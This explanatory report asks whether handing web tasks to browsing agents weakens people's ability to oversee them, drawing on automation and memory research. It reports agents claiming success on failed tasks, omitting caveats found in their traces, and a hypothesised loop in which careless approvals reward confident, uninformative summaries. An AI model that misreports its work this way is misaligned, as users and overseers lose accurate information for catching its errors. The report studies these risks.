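# Does delegating web browsing to AI agents erode the skills people need to oversee them?

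## What does a person overseeing a browsing agent have to do?

A browsing agent is an AI system that carries out a task on websites by itself, reading pages, clicking and typing until it has found, filled in or bought what its user asked for. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and Amazon have all released one. The agents make mistakes, and it is largely up to users to notice them. Oversight means noticing, judging and correcting an agent's errors before, during or after the task. It depends on knowledge of the web that people gained mostly by using it, so one worry is that people who hand their browsing over will become worse at checking it. No long-term study seems to have followed users of browsing agents. The evidence comes from older tools, such as search engines and satellite navigation, and from short experiments with agents.

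### From the request to the booking

A browsing agent combines a web browser with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model chooses what to do on each page. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) examined eight such products in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* and describe the loop these products share. Software sends the model a description of the current page. The model returns an action, such as clicking a link or typing into a box, and the software performs it in the browser. The loop then repeats with the resulting page or ends. The browser runs on the company's servers in some products and on the user's computer in others.

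Suppose a user asks for a refundable double room in Lisbon, within ten minutes' walk of the congress centre, for two nights from 12 March 2027, at under €150 a night. The model first makes a plan: find hotels near the congress centre, filter them by price and cancellation terms, compare what remains, and book one. It then repeats the loop dozens of times. Before it pays, it should stop at an approval prompt, a pause in which the agent asks the user to allow an action. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, quotes OpenAI's 2025 announcement of its agent, in which the company promised that the agent "requests permission before taking actions of consequence" and that the user could interrupt it, stop it or take over the browser at any point. A user who takes over clicks and types for a while, perhaps to enter a card number, and then lets the agent carry on. The agent ends with a final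 answer, usually accompanied by a trace, which is the record it shows of its plan, steps, reasons and screenshots.

A browsing agent does not ask its user about every choice. Ukani and colleagues found that Google's Project Mariner asked its user how to respond to a cookie banner, but they also list smaller decisions that an agent may make without asking, such as whether to sign up for a newsletter or stay logged in. Passi and Singh make the broader point that a person who uses an agent delegates discretion as well as action, because the agent decides how to reach the goal and then acts. It can make a mistake in either step, even if it does the other well.

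### Four errors in one booking

Suppose the agent reports success, with a refundable double room five minutes from the congress centre, Friday to Sunday, at €142 a night. Any of the following errors could have produced that answer. All are silent errors, meaning they trigger no warning and leave a plausible result.

The date may be wrong. The hotel's form takes an arrival date, with the month before the day, and a number of nights. The agent types 12/03/2027 for 12 March, and the site searches for 3 December. Both dates are Fridays, so the weekday doesn't reveal the error. To catch it, the user has to know that date formats differ between sites and read the month in the confirmation or in the screenshot of the completed form. Date fields vary enough that *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026), a set of mock websites for testing agents, includes six versions, from pop-up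 calendars to boxes for a typed date.

The agent may have missed a fee. It compares hotels using the price in the search results, which is €142 a night. The checkout page then adds a €30 cleaning charge, which brings the stay to €314, or €157 a night, and puts it over the limit. Someone who has booked a few rooms half expects a charge like this and checks the total. They can do that in the approval prompt if it shows the total. Otherwise, they have to open the checkout page.

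The claim of a five-minute walk may come from a poor source, such as a list of "best hotels near the congress centre" whose publisher earns a commission on every booking. A map shows that the walk takes 35 minutes. The booking form and the price are correct, so reviewing the checkout page carefully won't reveal the error. The user has to open the page the claim came from, recognise what sort of page it is and compare the claim with a map.

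The user also asked for a "refundable" rate, meaning money back, but at this hotel the word means credit towards a later stay. The agent chose one meaning without saying so. This may be the hardest of the four errors to see, since the final answer repeats the user's own word. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate other desktop programs as well as a browser, and list "assumptions and decisions under ambiguity" among three common patterns of failure. To notice the error, the user must first realise that the request was ambiguous, and then read the cancellation terms or find the step in the trace where the agent picked the rate.

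### The skills that noticing takes

Some of the work comes before the agent starts. A request for "money back if I cancel by the day before, and under €300 in total with all fees" would have made two of the four errors much less likely. To write a request like this, a person has to foresee how a reasonable reading of the task could lead to a mistake, which is easier if they have met the problem before.

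The user also needs to know how websites behave and where their design misleads. Date formats vary between forms, charges appear late, and the top result may be an advertisement. Judging sources is a separate skill, because a person can be quick with booking forms and still trust a commission-driven list. The user also has to recognise an implausible result, which in this case requires a rough idea of what rooms cost. If every other hotel near the congress centre costs €250 that weekend, a room at €142 is worth checking, and the check would reveal the December date.

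Finally, the user has to know where to look in a trace. Of several dozen steps in the Lisbon booking, perhaps three matter: the completed date form, the page with the rate's conditions and the checkout total. The trace can also contain information that the answer omits. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on everyday web tasks, describes a request for US wage figures in which the agent used software developers as a stand-in for machine-learning engineers. The agent found that the official category also included testers and quality-assurance analysts, but did not mention this in the table and summary it delivered.

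Screenshots have limits as evidence, however. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a report on training one such agent, describes runs that looked successful even though the site's database showed an empty cart or an unsubmitted booking.

For a purchase, the confirmation email or the bookings page in the user's own account is better proof. A user who checks late may not be able to tell an agent's error from a new price. When Huang and colleagues rechecked one fixed set of answers against the live web after 30 days, the average score had fallen from 69 to 61 percent because the pages had changed.

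Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing its actions, having control over it, and intervening in time. They point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. Their fieldwork was in a computational biology laboratory, but the point easily extends to web browsing. A product can provide a pause button and a trace of the agent's actions, but users have to supply much of the knowledge themselves. People learn how websites behave, which sources to trust and what a hotel room should cost by browsing, and delegation removes that practice. Using an agent does give them practice in writing requests and, if they open the traces, in reading them.

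### Terms for how oversight weakens

Cognitive offloading is the use of a tool to reduce the mental work a task demands, as when the Lisbon traveller lets the agent track six hotels' prices. It can be harmless, but it may lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a traveller who always used to look for fees added at checkout might stop expecting them after two years of delegated bookings. Missed learning is never gaining a skill because a tool did the work from the start. A teenager whose first bookings all go through an agent, for instance, might never discover that a checkout page can add charges. Testing the same people before and after they start using a tool can reveal deskilling, but detecting missed learning requires comparing them with people who learned without the tool.

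People can also fail to use skills they still have. Automation complacency is checking a system less because it is usually right, as when a user approves the twenty-first booking without reading the total because the first twenty were fine. Automation bias is accepting a system's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A user with this bias sees 35 minutes on the map but books anyway because the agent's answer was five minutes. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to come next. A user who has it knows that the agent has reached the payment page, that this rate is refunded only as credit and that the next click spends money.

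### How often agents fail, and what they report

The best agents of autumn 2026 still fail a large share of ordinary web tasks. Huang and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and software on 77 such tasks, including shopping comparisons and travel plans. The two best, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, passed 55 percent, and the pass rate across all runs was 32 percent. No combination passed more than 48 percent of the comparison and selection tasks, which are the closest to the Lisbon request. The grading was strict and many of the leading agents' errors were small, so some failed answers may still be useful. Most of the agents were programming tools with web access, which may behave differently from consumer browsing agents.

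Huang and colleagues found the same types of fault as in the hotel example. Among four high-scoring combinations, 9.1 of every 100 scored parts of the output lost marks because a claim went beyond what the cited page supported, 6.4 because the cited page did not contain the value, and 7.5 because the agent had not looked into a need that the request implied. For example, one user wanted a quick look at the market before buying a cabin to rent out near Asheville, North Carolina, and the agent never checked whether local rules allowed short-term rentals there.

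Tasks that span several websites seem to be harder for agents. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), an agent completed 76 percent of tasks on a single site but 35 percent of those that required moving between sites, though there were only 48 of the latter. The Lisbon request is a multi-site task because it involves a map and a booking page. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) covered agents including the consumer browsers ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet, and found that most had a complete success rate close to zero on long tasks that combine research with producing a document.

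It matters just as much to the person overseeing whether a failed agent reports the failure, and often it does not. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. The agent's average score was above the human reference. It fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71, and 64 of the 71 failures ended with a claim of success. In 61 of those 64, the agent mentioned no obstacle. None of the failed runs ended with the agent declaring failure. Of the other seven, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one.

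The agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, or about four times in five. That accuracy could make users complacent, even though the errors are frequent enough to matter. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception, and the agent's working notes often recorded trouble. Phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" appeared in 83 percent of failed runs and 45 percent of successful ones, although failed runs were also longer, which left more room for such phrases. A user who opened the trace would sometimes have seen a warning that was missing from the final message. The warning signs were weaker in browser tasks, where an automatic alarm that relied partly on them caught only 22 percent of failures. The failures it missed typically ended quickly, with few visible signs of trouble.

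These results come from one agent on one flawed test. Epoch AI's review of the test, *OSWorld*, found that most of the tasks were simple but that success often depended on how one read an ambiguous instruction. In some of the 64 false claims, the agent may therefore have read the task differently from the people who wrote the scoring. For the user, these would still be errors of the same kind as the hotel credit.

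Emelyanov and colleagues found a similar gap between reported and actual success on 152 website tasks, 45 of them hotel searches. One combination of model and software reported finishing every task but met the conditions on only 59 percent. The best combination also reported finishing every task and met the conditions on 82 percent. With other software, some agents completed tasks but never reported it. The sites were in Russian and most of the models were smaller ones, so the percentages may not carry over to leading products, but they give little reason to accept an agent's report of success as a check on its work.

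### How many people use them

Few people yet buy or book through agents. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that run errands online, both launched in September 2026, and Muse topped the US App Store the following month, according to TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026). Yet *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or fewer than two in a million. DoorDash's chief executive spoke of several hundred orders in total, and Airbnb's called the number of agent bookings "very non-material". These counts are probably low, because they might miss agents that click through the ordinary website in a user's own browser. Uber's chief executive explained the limited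 use by saying that ordering a ride takes a median of 50 seconds, so an agent saves little time.

Surveys give higher figures. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, describes a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8 percent said they used agents and 40 percent would hand over at least one task. Channel V Media, the public relations firm that published the survey, sells help with appearing in AI answers and did not disclose how the survey defined an agent. Interest in AI shopping in general also looks limited. Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, reports that 72 percent of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping. Asking a chatbot for information is far more common, and about four in ten US adults said they did so in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Many people have therefore handed over part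 of their searching, but very few can have delegated whole tasks long enough to lose the habit of doing them.

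## Why might delegation weaken oversight?

The worry that people who delegate work become worse at supervising it predates the web. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automatic control of industrial plants left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less easily the less often they need it. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may therefore perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than running the plant normally.

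Operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval prompt may work no better if users habitually click through it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

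Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. They argue that extended use of AI systems degrades the mental capacities that reliable oversight requires, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal while approving actions, following a multi-step plan and reading a trace that grows faster than anyone can review it. Their position paper draws on studies of earlier automation, chatbots and coding agents rather than a new experiment.

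The comparison with control rooms is imperfect because Bainbridge's operators might have only minutes or seconds to act, while someone checking a hotel booking before paying can usually take as long as they like. Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. But the operators also had alarms and a supervisor to call, and the person checking the booking has neither.

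### The argument in four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Delegating a task reduces the practice a person gets at it.
2. With less practice, the person's skill weakens or never forms.
3. Noticing an agent's errors takes that skill.
4. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

If all four are true, people who delegate more will catch a smaller share of their agents' errors.

Delegation probably reduces practice, but by less than the amount of delegated work suggests. A traveller who asks an agent to compare twelve hotels, but would have looked at only two, loses the practice of looking at two. Checking the agent's work may also count as practice.

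*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research showing that skills decay without use, and that cognitive and accuracy-based skills decay faster than physical ones. Nobody seems to have measured how fast web skills decay. Most people who use an agent still browse for other purposes, which should slow the loss. But websites change, so someone who stops booking hotels by hand can fall out of date without forgetting anything.

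*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes older experiments by Wickens and Kessel, in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation. The difference came from what the operators were doing at the time, so it is better evidence for lost situation awareness than for fading skill.

The easiest claim to dispute is that nothing makes up for the loss. Gan and Gan note that simulations and other designed exercises might maintain a skill without the routine work that first taught it. More accurate agents or automatic checks could also let fewer errors reach the user. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the person needs the displaced skill only in limited circumstances. Many web errands may fit that description.

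### Five routes to a missed error

Fading skill is only one reason a user might miss an error, and some of the others disappear as soon as the user pays attention again. The clearest example is complacency. After approving twenty bookings, a user may stop reading the total, but they can start reading it again on the next one.

Attention also restores situation awareness, but more slowly. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a user who comes back to an agent at the payment page has to work out from the trace which hotels the agent rejected, which rate it chose and why.

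Attention alone does not reverse deskilling. A user who has lost the skill can read every line of a page and still not expect a cleaning charge on the next one. Practice should restore the skill, and *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this the most straightforward remedy in principle. Missed learning is harder to repair because there is no earlier skill to restore. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could fill the gap, since people understand and remember little of what they have never used. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Browsing agents are at the same stage now, since nearly everyone who uses one learned to browse the web by hand. Experiments on today's users may therefore overstate how well the next generation will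 check an agent's work.

Delegation might also leave people overconfident in their ability to judge an agent's work. The economist David Autor told Fortune that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported higher confidence even after the AI had erred. Overconfident people need feedback on the errors they have missed. Concentrating harder won't necessarily help them, because they may study a booking closely and still wrongly assume that "refundable" means money back.

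One route can also lead to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a progression in which reviewers trust the output too much, tire of approval requests, disengage and eventually lose the knowledge the job requires. In the hotel example, a user who becomes complacent and stops reading the totals also loses practice at reading them.

### Looking, recognising and acting

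The catch rate is the product of three probabilities:

catch rate = P(looking) × P(recognising, having looked) × P(acting, having recognised)

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. The user looks in the right place for 80 of them, recognises 64 and acts on 60, for a catch rate of 60 percent. If the user becomes complacent and looks in the right place for only 40, then with the same abilities they recognise 32 and act on 30. If the user still looks in the right place for 80 but recognises only 32, they also act on 30. The catch rate halves in both cases, but a reminder to check would help only the complacent user.

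Skill affects whether people check for problems, as well as whether they recognise them. Someone who knows what rooms usually cost will look twice at a suspiciously cheap one, while someone who doesn't will see no reason to. When people check less, the cause may therefore be lost skill, even though it looks like complacency.

Skimming may also be a sensible choice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a review as a decision that weighs the effort of checking against its benefits. It cites research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. By that reasoning, a user who barely glances at a €6 parking payment isn't necessarily complacent.

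The last factor is acting, and people can fail to act even when the other two factors hold. A guest who spots the cancellation terms after paying has recognised the error too late to avoid it. Automation bias can also stop people from acting on what they have seen. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that this bias affects experts and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

### How many errors get through

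A lower catch rate does not always mean more missed errors, because the number missed is the number of tasks times the agent's error rate times the share of errors the user fails to catch. The figures below are illustrative, though an error rate of 20 in 100 is close to the failure rate Kumar and colleagues measured on desktop tasks.

| Tasks delegated | Errors by the agent | Catch rate | Errors missed |
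|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 400 | 20 | 60% | 8 |

When the agent's errors fall from 20 to 5 in 100 tasks, the user misses fewer errors even though their catch rate has halved. A user who caught none would miss 5, still fewer than the 8 missed before. If the number of tasks stays constant, no loss of skill could cancel out this improvement in the agent.

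Delegating more tasks can increase the total number of missed errors. If the user responds to the better agent by delegating 400 tasks, 14 errors get through, compared with the original 8. The total passes 8 at about 229 tasks. The weaker oversight accounts for 6 of the 14, since a 60 percent catch rate would have left 8. The user may not be worse off, because they have had four times as much work done, with fewer missed errors per task, and they would have made some mistakes by hand.

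Even if people delegate the same number of tasks, fewer missed errors can cost more in total if each one is more serious. Eight missed errors at €15 each cost €120, while 3.5 at €100 each cost €350. This might happen if people trust a more reliable agent with flights and insurance as well as cinema tickets.

There is also a reason to expect the catch rate to fall as agents improve. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model, which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from dealing with an AI system's failures, while their skill erodes whenever they are not engaged. To keep their skill, they must stay engaged in at least this share of cases:

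h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the system's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from a failure, and γ is how fast skill erodes. If φ is 1 and γ is 0.05, h is 20 percent for a system that fails 20 times in 100, and 50 percent for one that fails 5 times in 100. These values are arbitrary, but h always rises as failures become rarer. People may also learn from checking correct work, which would weaken the effect, but it would disappear only if they learned as much from that as from diagnosing a failure.

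### Careless approvals as training signals

Mitchell and colleagues propose that weak oversight could also make agents harder to oversee. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge agents in use by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users object. Suppose a tired user approves the Lisbon booking because the summary sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour similar summaries, which are short and confident and don't explain what "refundable" means. Users can approve these more easily without thinking, so the next approvals are even less reliable evidence that the work was right. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure.

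Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential" and do not show it operating in any product. For it to work, developers would have to train on approvals without comparing them with outcomes, careless users would have to favour output that is easy to skim, and that output would have to make them more careless still. Research showing that people prefer, and place more trust in, chatbots that agree with them indirectly supports the second condition. But other signals could interrupt the loop. For example, a guest who learns that the refund is only credit may complain, and a developer could give the complaint more weight than the earlier click. Developers are also moving towards feedback from AI systems, which would reduce the influence of human approvals, careless or not. Mitchell and colleagues see that shift as a further loss of human correction.

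### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the effects are modest and will shrink as people gain experience, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. History offers some support for this. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) note that earlier aids, from writing to digital computation, often led people to reorganise their mental work rather than to think less well. They see the danger in "unstructured delegation", where people hand over evaluation as well as effort and adopt no new practices to keep their own judgement in use. Yao mentions a study in which call-centre workers handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they started using it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence that AI weakens unaided performance as one contested observational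 study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings, set against a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engines return results for the user to evaluate, whereas agents take actions the user must authorise. Tracking a plan while an agent carries it out is harder than judging a page. They add that reports of mental decline and wandering attention are already accumulating, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

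The contrast with search engines is the strongest part of the reply, and it suggests another reason adaptation could be slow. Someone who clicks on a useless search result usually finds out within seconds, but they may not discover an agent's silent error for weeks, if ever. Bainbridge thought operators developed knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked.

The reports of decline are weaker evidence. Some are users' own accounts, and the brain-activity study that Mitchell and colleagues cite followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay-writing sessions. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note that the study measured activity and recall around the task and did not establish permanent change. They describe whether AI causes irreversible decline as an open question. Rapid progress in agents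 may weaken oversight, but it should also leave fewer errors to catch. But Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that training models to reason better made them more likely to invent or misuse tools.

### An experiment to test the argument

Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument in an experiment with browsing agents. Such an experiment would first measure how well perhaps a thousand people catch an agent's errors, then randomly assign them to heavy or light delegation for six months. One group would hand nearly all its bookings, purchases and forms to an agent, while the other would do most of them by hand. Logs would record how much browsing each person did. Everyone would then oversee the same agent on the same tasks. Researchers would plant errors in some of the tasks, such as a swapped date or a late fee, to test whether people catch them.

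The tasks without errors matter as well, because a user who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure that allows for this:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who catches 60 percent of errors scores about 1.90 if they wrongly reject 5 percent of correct tasks, but 0.78 if they wrongly reject 30 percent. By Gan and Gan's estimate, the score has a standard error of about 0.25 even with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, so researchers would have to pool results across many people.

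Testing in stages would help to separate complacency from lost skill. Participants would first oversee the agent as they normally do, then with an instruction to check everything, and finally with the relevant page in front of them. If heavy delegators did worse at first but caught up when told to check, complacency would be the likely cause. If they still missed the error with the page open, they had probably lost skill. To detect missed learning, researchers would need a separate group of beginners, such as teenagers who had never booked a room. They should also plant some harmless errors during the six months, since people who know they are being tested may look harder than usual.

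*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines two effects that such a study could measure. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have long had an algorithm's help and people receiving it for the first time. The skilling effect is the difference between people who lose the help after long use and people who never had it. The habituation effect is closer to the overseer's situation, because the overseer still has the agent, but it can reflect both complacency and lost skill. Having both groups browse by hand, as measuring the skilling effect would require, helps to separate lost skill from complacency. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

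Gan and Gan propose a similar long-term study of workplace teams. They say their case would be weaker if it found that skill remained stable despite less practice, or that training could preserve it at modest cost.

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the closest existing trial. Some patent lawyers were randomly given an AI drafting tool for three months, and then both groups reviewed a draft without it. Of the 133 lawyers enrolled at 11 US firms, 91 completed the trial, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026). In the unaided review, senior lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, and more of them did either poorly or well. This counts against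 the simple argument that using AI makes everyone worse at checking. But a lawyer who drafts with an assistant still does much of the work, unlike a traveller who delegates a whole booking. The finding about juniors is also fragile, because only 24 of them took the unaided test, 7 of them in the control group (*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary, 2026). Google funded the trial and supplied the tool.

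## Did search engines and satellite navigation weaken memory and wayfinding?

Search engines and satellite navigation took over parts of people's mental work years before browsing agents existed, so any lasting damage from delegation should appear first among their users. Users might do badly without such a tool for three reasons. They may have lost an ability. They may never have stored particular information, such as a fact or a street layout, although they could still learn it. Or people with weaker abilities to begin with may rely on the tool more. The memory experiments mostly show that people didn't store information. Some of the wayfinding evidence shows the same thing and some is only correlational, while the evidence for a lost ability comes largely from 13 people.

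### The Google effect

The Google effect is people's tendency to remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. The name comes from *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), in which Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported four experiments. They built on the idea of transactive memory, in which couples or colleagues each remember part of the information they share, and who knows the rest. They suggested that people had come to rely on the Internet in the same way.

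Three of the experiments tested memory. In one, people typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save the facts, and they later recalled fewer than the half who believed it would erase them. Asking people to try to remember made no clear difference. In another experiment, the computer displayed a message after each fact to show whether it had been saved or erased, and people later recognised the erased facts best. In the last, the computer saved each fact in one of six folders. People could name the right folder for about half of the facts but recalled only about a quarter of the facts themselves. The folder task was easier, though, since there were only six names to choose from.

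In all three results, people never stored the information well. They did better when they believed the computer would not help them, so the results don't show that their memory had weakened. The results also don't show an effect specific to search engines. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the study did not involve the Internet, and that people might have remembered just as little after writing the facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend.

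The remaining experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of the Internet. People answered a set of easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was blue or red. A word that is on someone's mind tends to distract them from its colour and slow them down. After hard questions, people were slower to identify the colour of "Google" and "Yahoo" than of "Nike" and "Target".

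Later attempts to find this effect have failed. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), repeated one experiment from each of 21 papers and confirmed 13 of the results. They generally took the first experiment in each paper that reported a significant effect, so they tested the colour task and not the memory experiments. With 234 participants, they found no such slowing. The original team had not answered requests for materials, so Camerer and colleagues wrote their own version. Sparrow later objected that this version gave people one six-digit number to remember through a whole block of words, while the original gave them a new number for each word. The replicators thought this an implausible explanation for the failure but could not rule it out.

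A replication in Berlin, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020), addressed these objections. It used a new number for every word, never repeated a word and replaced dated terms with current ones. After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to Internet words and 825 to other words. The data were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Yet 57 of the 78 people who answered a final question said they would normally look up a hard question online. The Berlin paper also identified problems in the original study. The original's main result came from four words, which each person saw only once after each set of questions, and it isn't clear whether 46 or 69 people took part. *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty* (Shaw, 2022)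 reported another null result.

These failures concern what comes to mind when people are stuck, not the memory experiments, which seem to hold up better. Schooler and Storm (2021) state a condition on the memory effect in their title, *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information, if the saving process is perceived as reliable*. Offloading may also change which errors people make. In *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2020), people who expected to have their written lists at recall remembered fewer of the listed words than people who did not, and falsely recalled more of certain words that had never been on the lists. One explanation is that they remembered the gist of a list but not the wording. Someone who has delegated a booking might similarly remember that it was for a cheap, refundable room, but not what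 the terms said.

### What saving frees and searching inflates

Forgetting what a computer has saved can be useful. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Storm and Stone had people study one file of words and then a second. When people had saved the first file and expected to get it back, they remembered more of the second, probably because the first no longer interfered with learning it. The benefit disappeared when saving had proved unreliable or when the first file held too few words to interfere.

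People gave up one list and learned another better, so this is neither a lost ability nor a simple failure to store. A traveller who lets an agent track six hotels' prices may likewise have more attention left for the cancellation terms. But Storm and Stone gave people the second list and told them to learn it, whereas nothing makes the traveller read the terms.

Searching can also change how much people think they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil asked some people to look up answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the Internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge.

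These ratings were made shortly after a search, so they don't show that people lost an ability or changed in a lasting way. They are still the closest evidence from search engines that overconfidence could lead people to miss errors. A person who has just watched an agent compare hotels might feel that they know the local market, even though they have read less than if they had searched themselves. However, Internet access does not always raise confidence. Ferguson, McLean and Risko, in *Answers at Your Fingertips* (2015), found that people were less willing to answer questions from memory when they could look the answers up.

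### Do people notice when someone changes their saved list?

People who rely on an outside record must decide whether to accept what it contains when they return to it. An agent's user faces a similar decision about the final answer and the trace. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) studied how people decide whether to accept a record by secretly altering their files.

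In the first experiment, 72 students listened to lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a file. The screen then went dark while they counted backwards in sevens for 30 seconds. When the file came back, they wrote down the words they had heard, consulting the file if they wished, and rated how sure they were of having heard each one. Three rounds went normally, which gave the students reason to trust the file. While they were counting in the fourth round, a researcher added a word at the top or in the middle of the typed list.

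All 72 students wrote down the added word. When it was in the middle of the list, they were on average 79 percent sure that they had heard it, compared with about 90 percent for words they really had heard. When it was at the top, they were 46 percent sure, partly because they were less confident about the first word of a list anyway. The researchers then asked whether anything had stood out in the final list. Of the students with the added word in the middle, 86 percent gave no sign of having noticed it, as did 56 percent of those with it at the top. When the researchers said that they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out, 28 percent found it in the middle and 53 percent at the top. Guessing would have succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

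Every student wrote the extra word down, but this overstates how thoroughly they were fooled. Nineteen of them gave it a confidence rating of zero. They may have thought that their job was to copy the file, and copying an extra word carried no penalty. If they did suspect the word, they had recognised the error without acting on it, which a count of the words they wrote down would have missed. Risko and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counted students as unaware only if they wrote the word down, were 100 percent sure of it and showed no knowledge of the change in their answers to three open questions. By that standard, 42 percent were unaware when the word was in the middle and 25 percent when it was at the top.

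A later experiment removed the copying and had 120 students judge one word at a time. With their files available, they accepted the added word about 78 percent of the time. In a test without the file, they accepted only 4 percent of new words. The students could therefore tell when a word was unfamiliar, but usually accepted it when it appeared in their own file. Habit may explain some of this, because all the other words in the test with the file were genuine and the students had been answering "yes" for three rounds. They seemed to hesitate, though, since those who accepted an added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word in that position.

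Reading the altered file also affected what people remembered. In the second of the three experiments, 40 students took a surprise test without their files, and 60 percent said the added word had been on the last list, compared with 66 percent for words that really had been on it. In the larger experiment, just under half accepted the added word in this test, compared with 70 percent for real ones. A person who checks a record against memory may therefore have only one chance to do it properly, because what they read can become part of the memory. After reading "refundable room, as requested" in an agent's summary, a user might come to believe they had seen the refund terms themselves.

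### Why people missed the added word

Risko and colleagues suspected that people had stored the real words poorly because they expected to have the file, and so had little to check the file against. Their experiments could not test this, because everyone expected the file. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) tested it with 160 people online in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*. Before the fourth list, they told half the participants that the file would not be available this time. Everyone then got the file anyway, with a word added in the middle.

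Of the people who had expected to have the file, 66 percent included the added word in their answers, compared with 44 percent of those who had expected to do without it. When asked to pick out the added word, 54 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second did so. Both groups had typed the same words into the same kind of file, so the difference came from what they expected while typing. This is good evidence that people find it harder to catch errors in information they haven't memorized. The obvious explanation is that the second group tried harder to learn the words, although Pereira and colleagues note that the file's unexpected return might also have made them suspicious.

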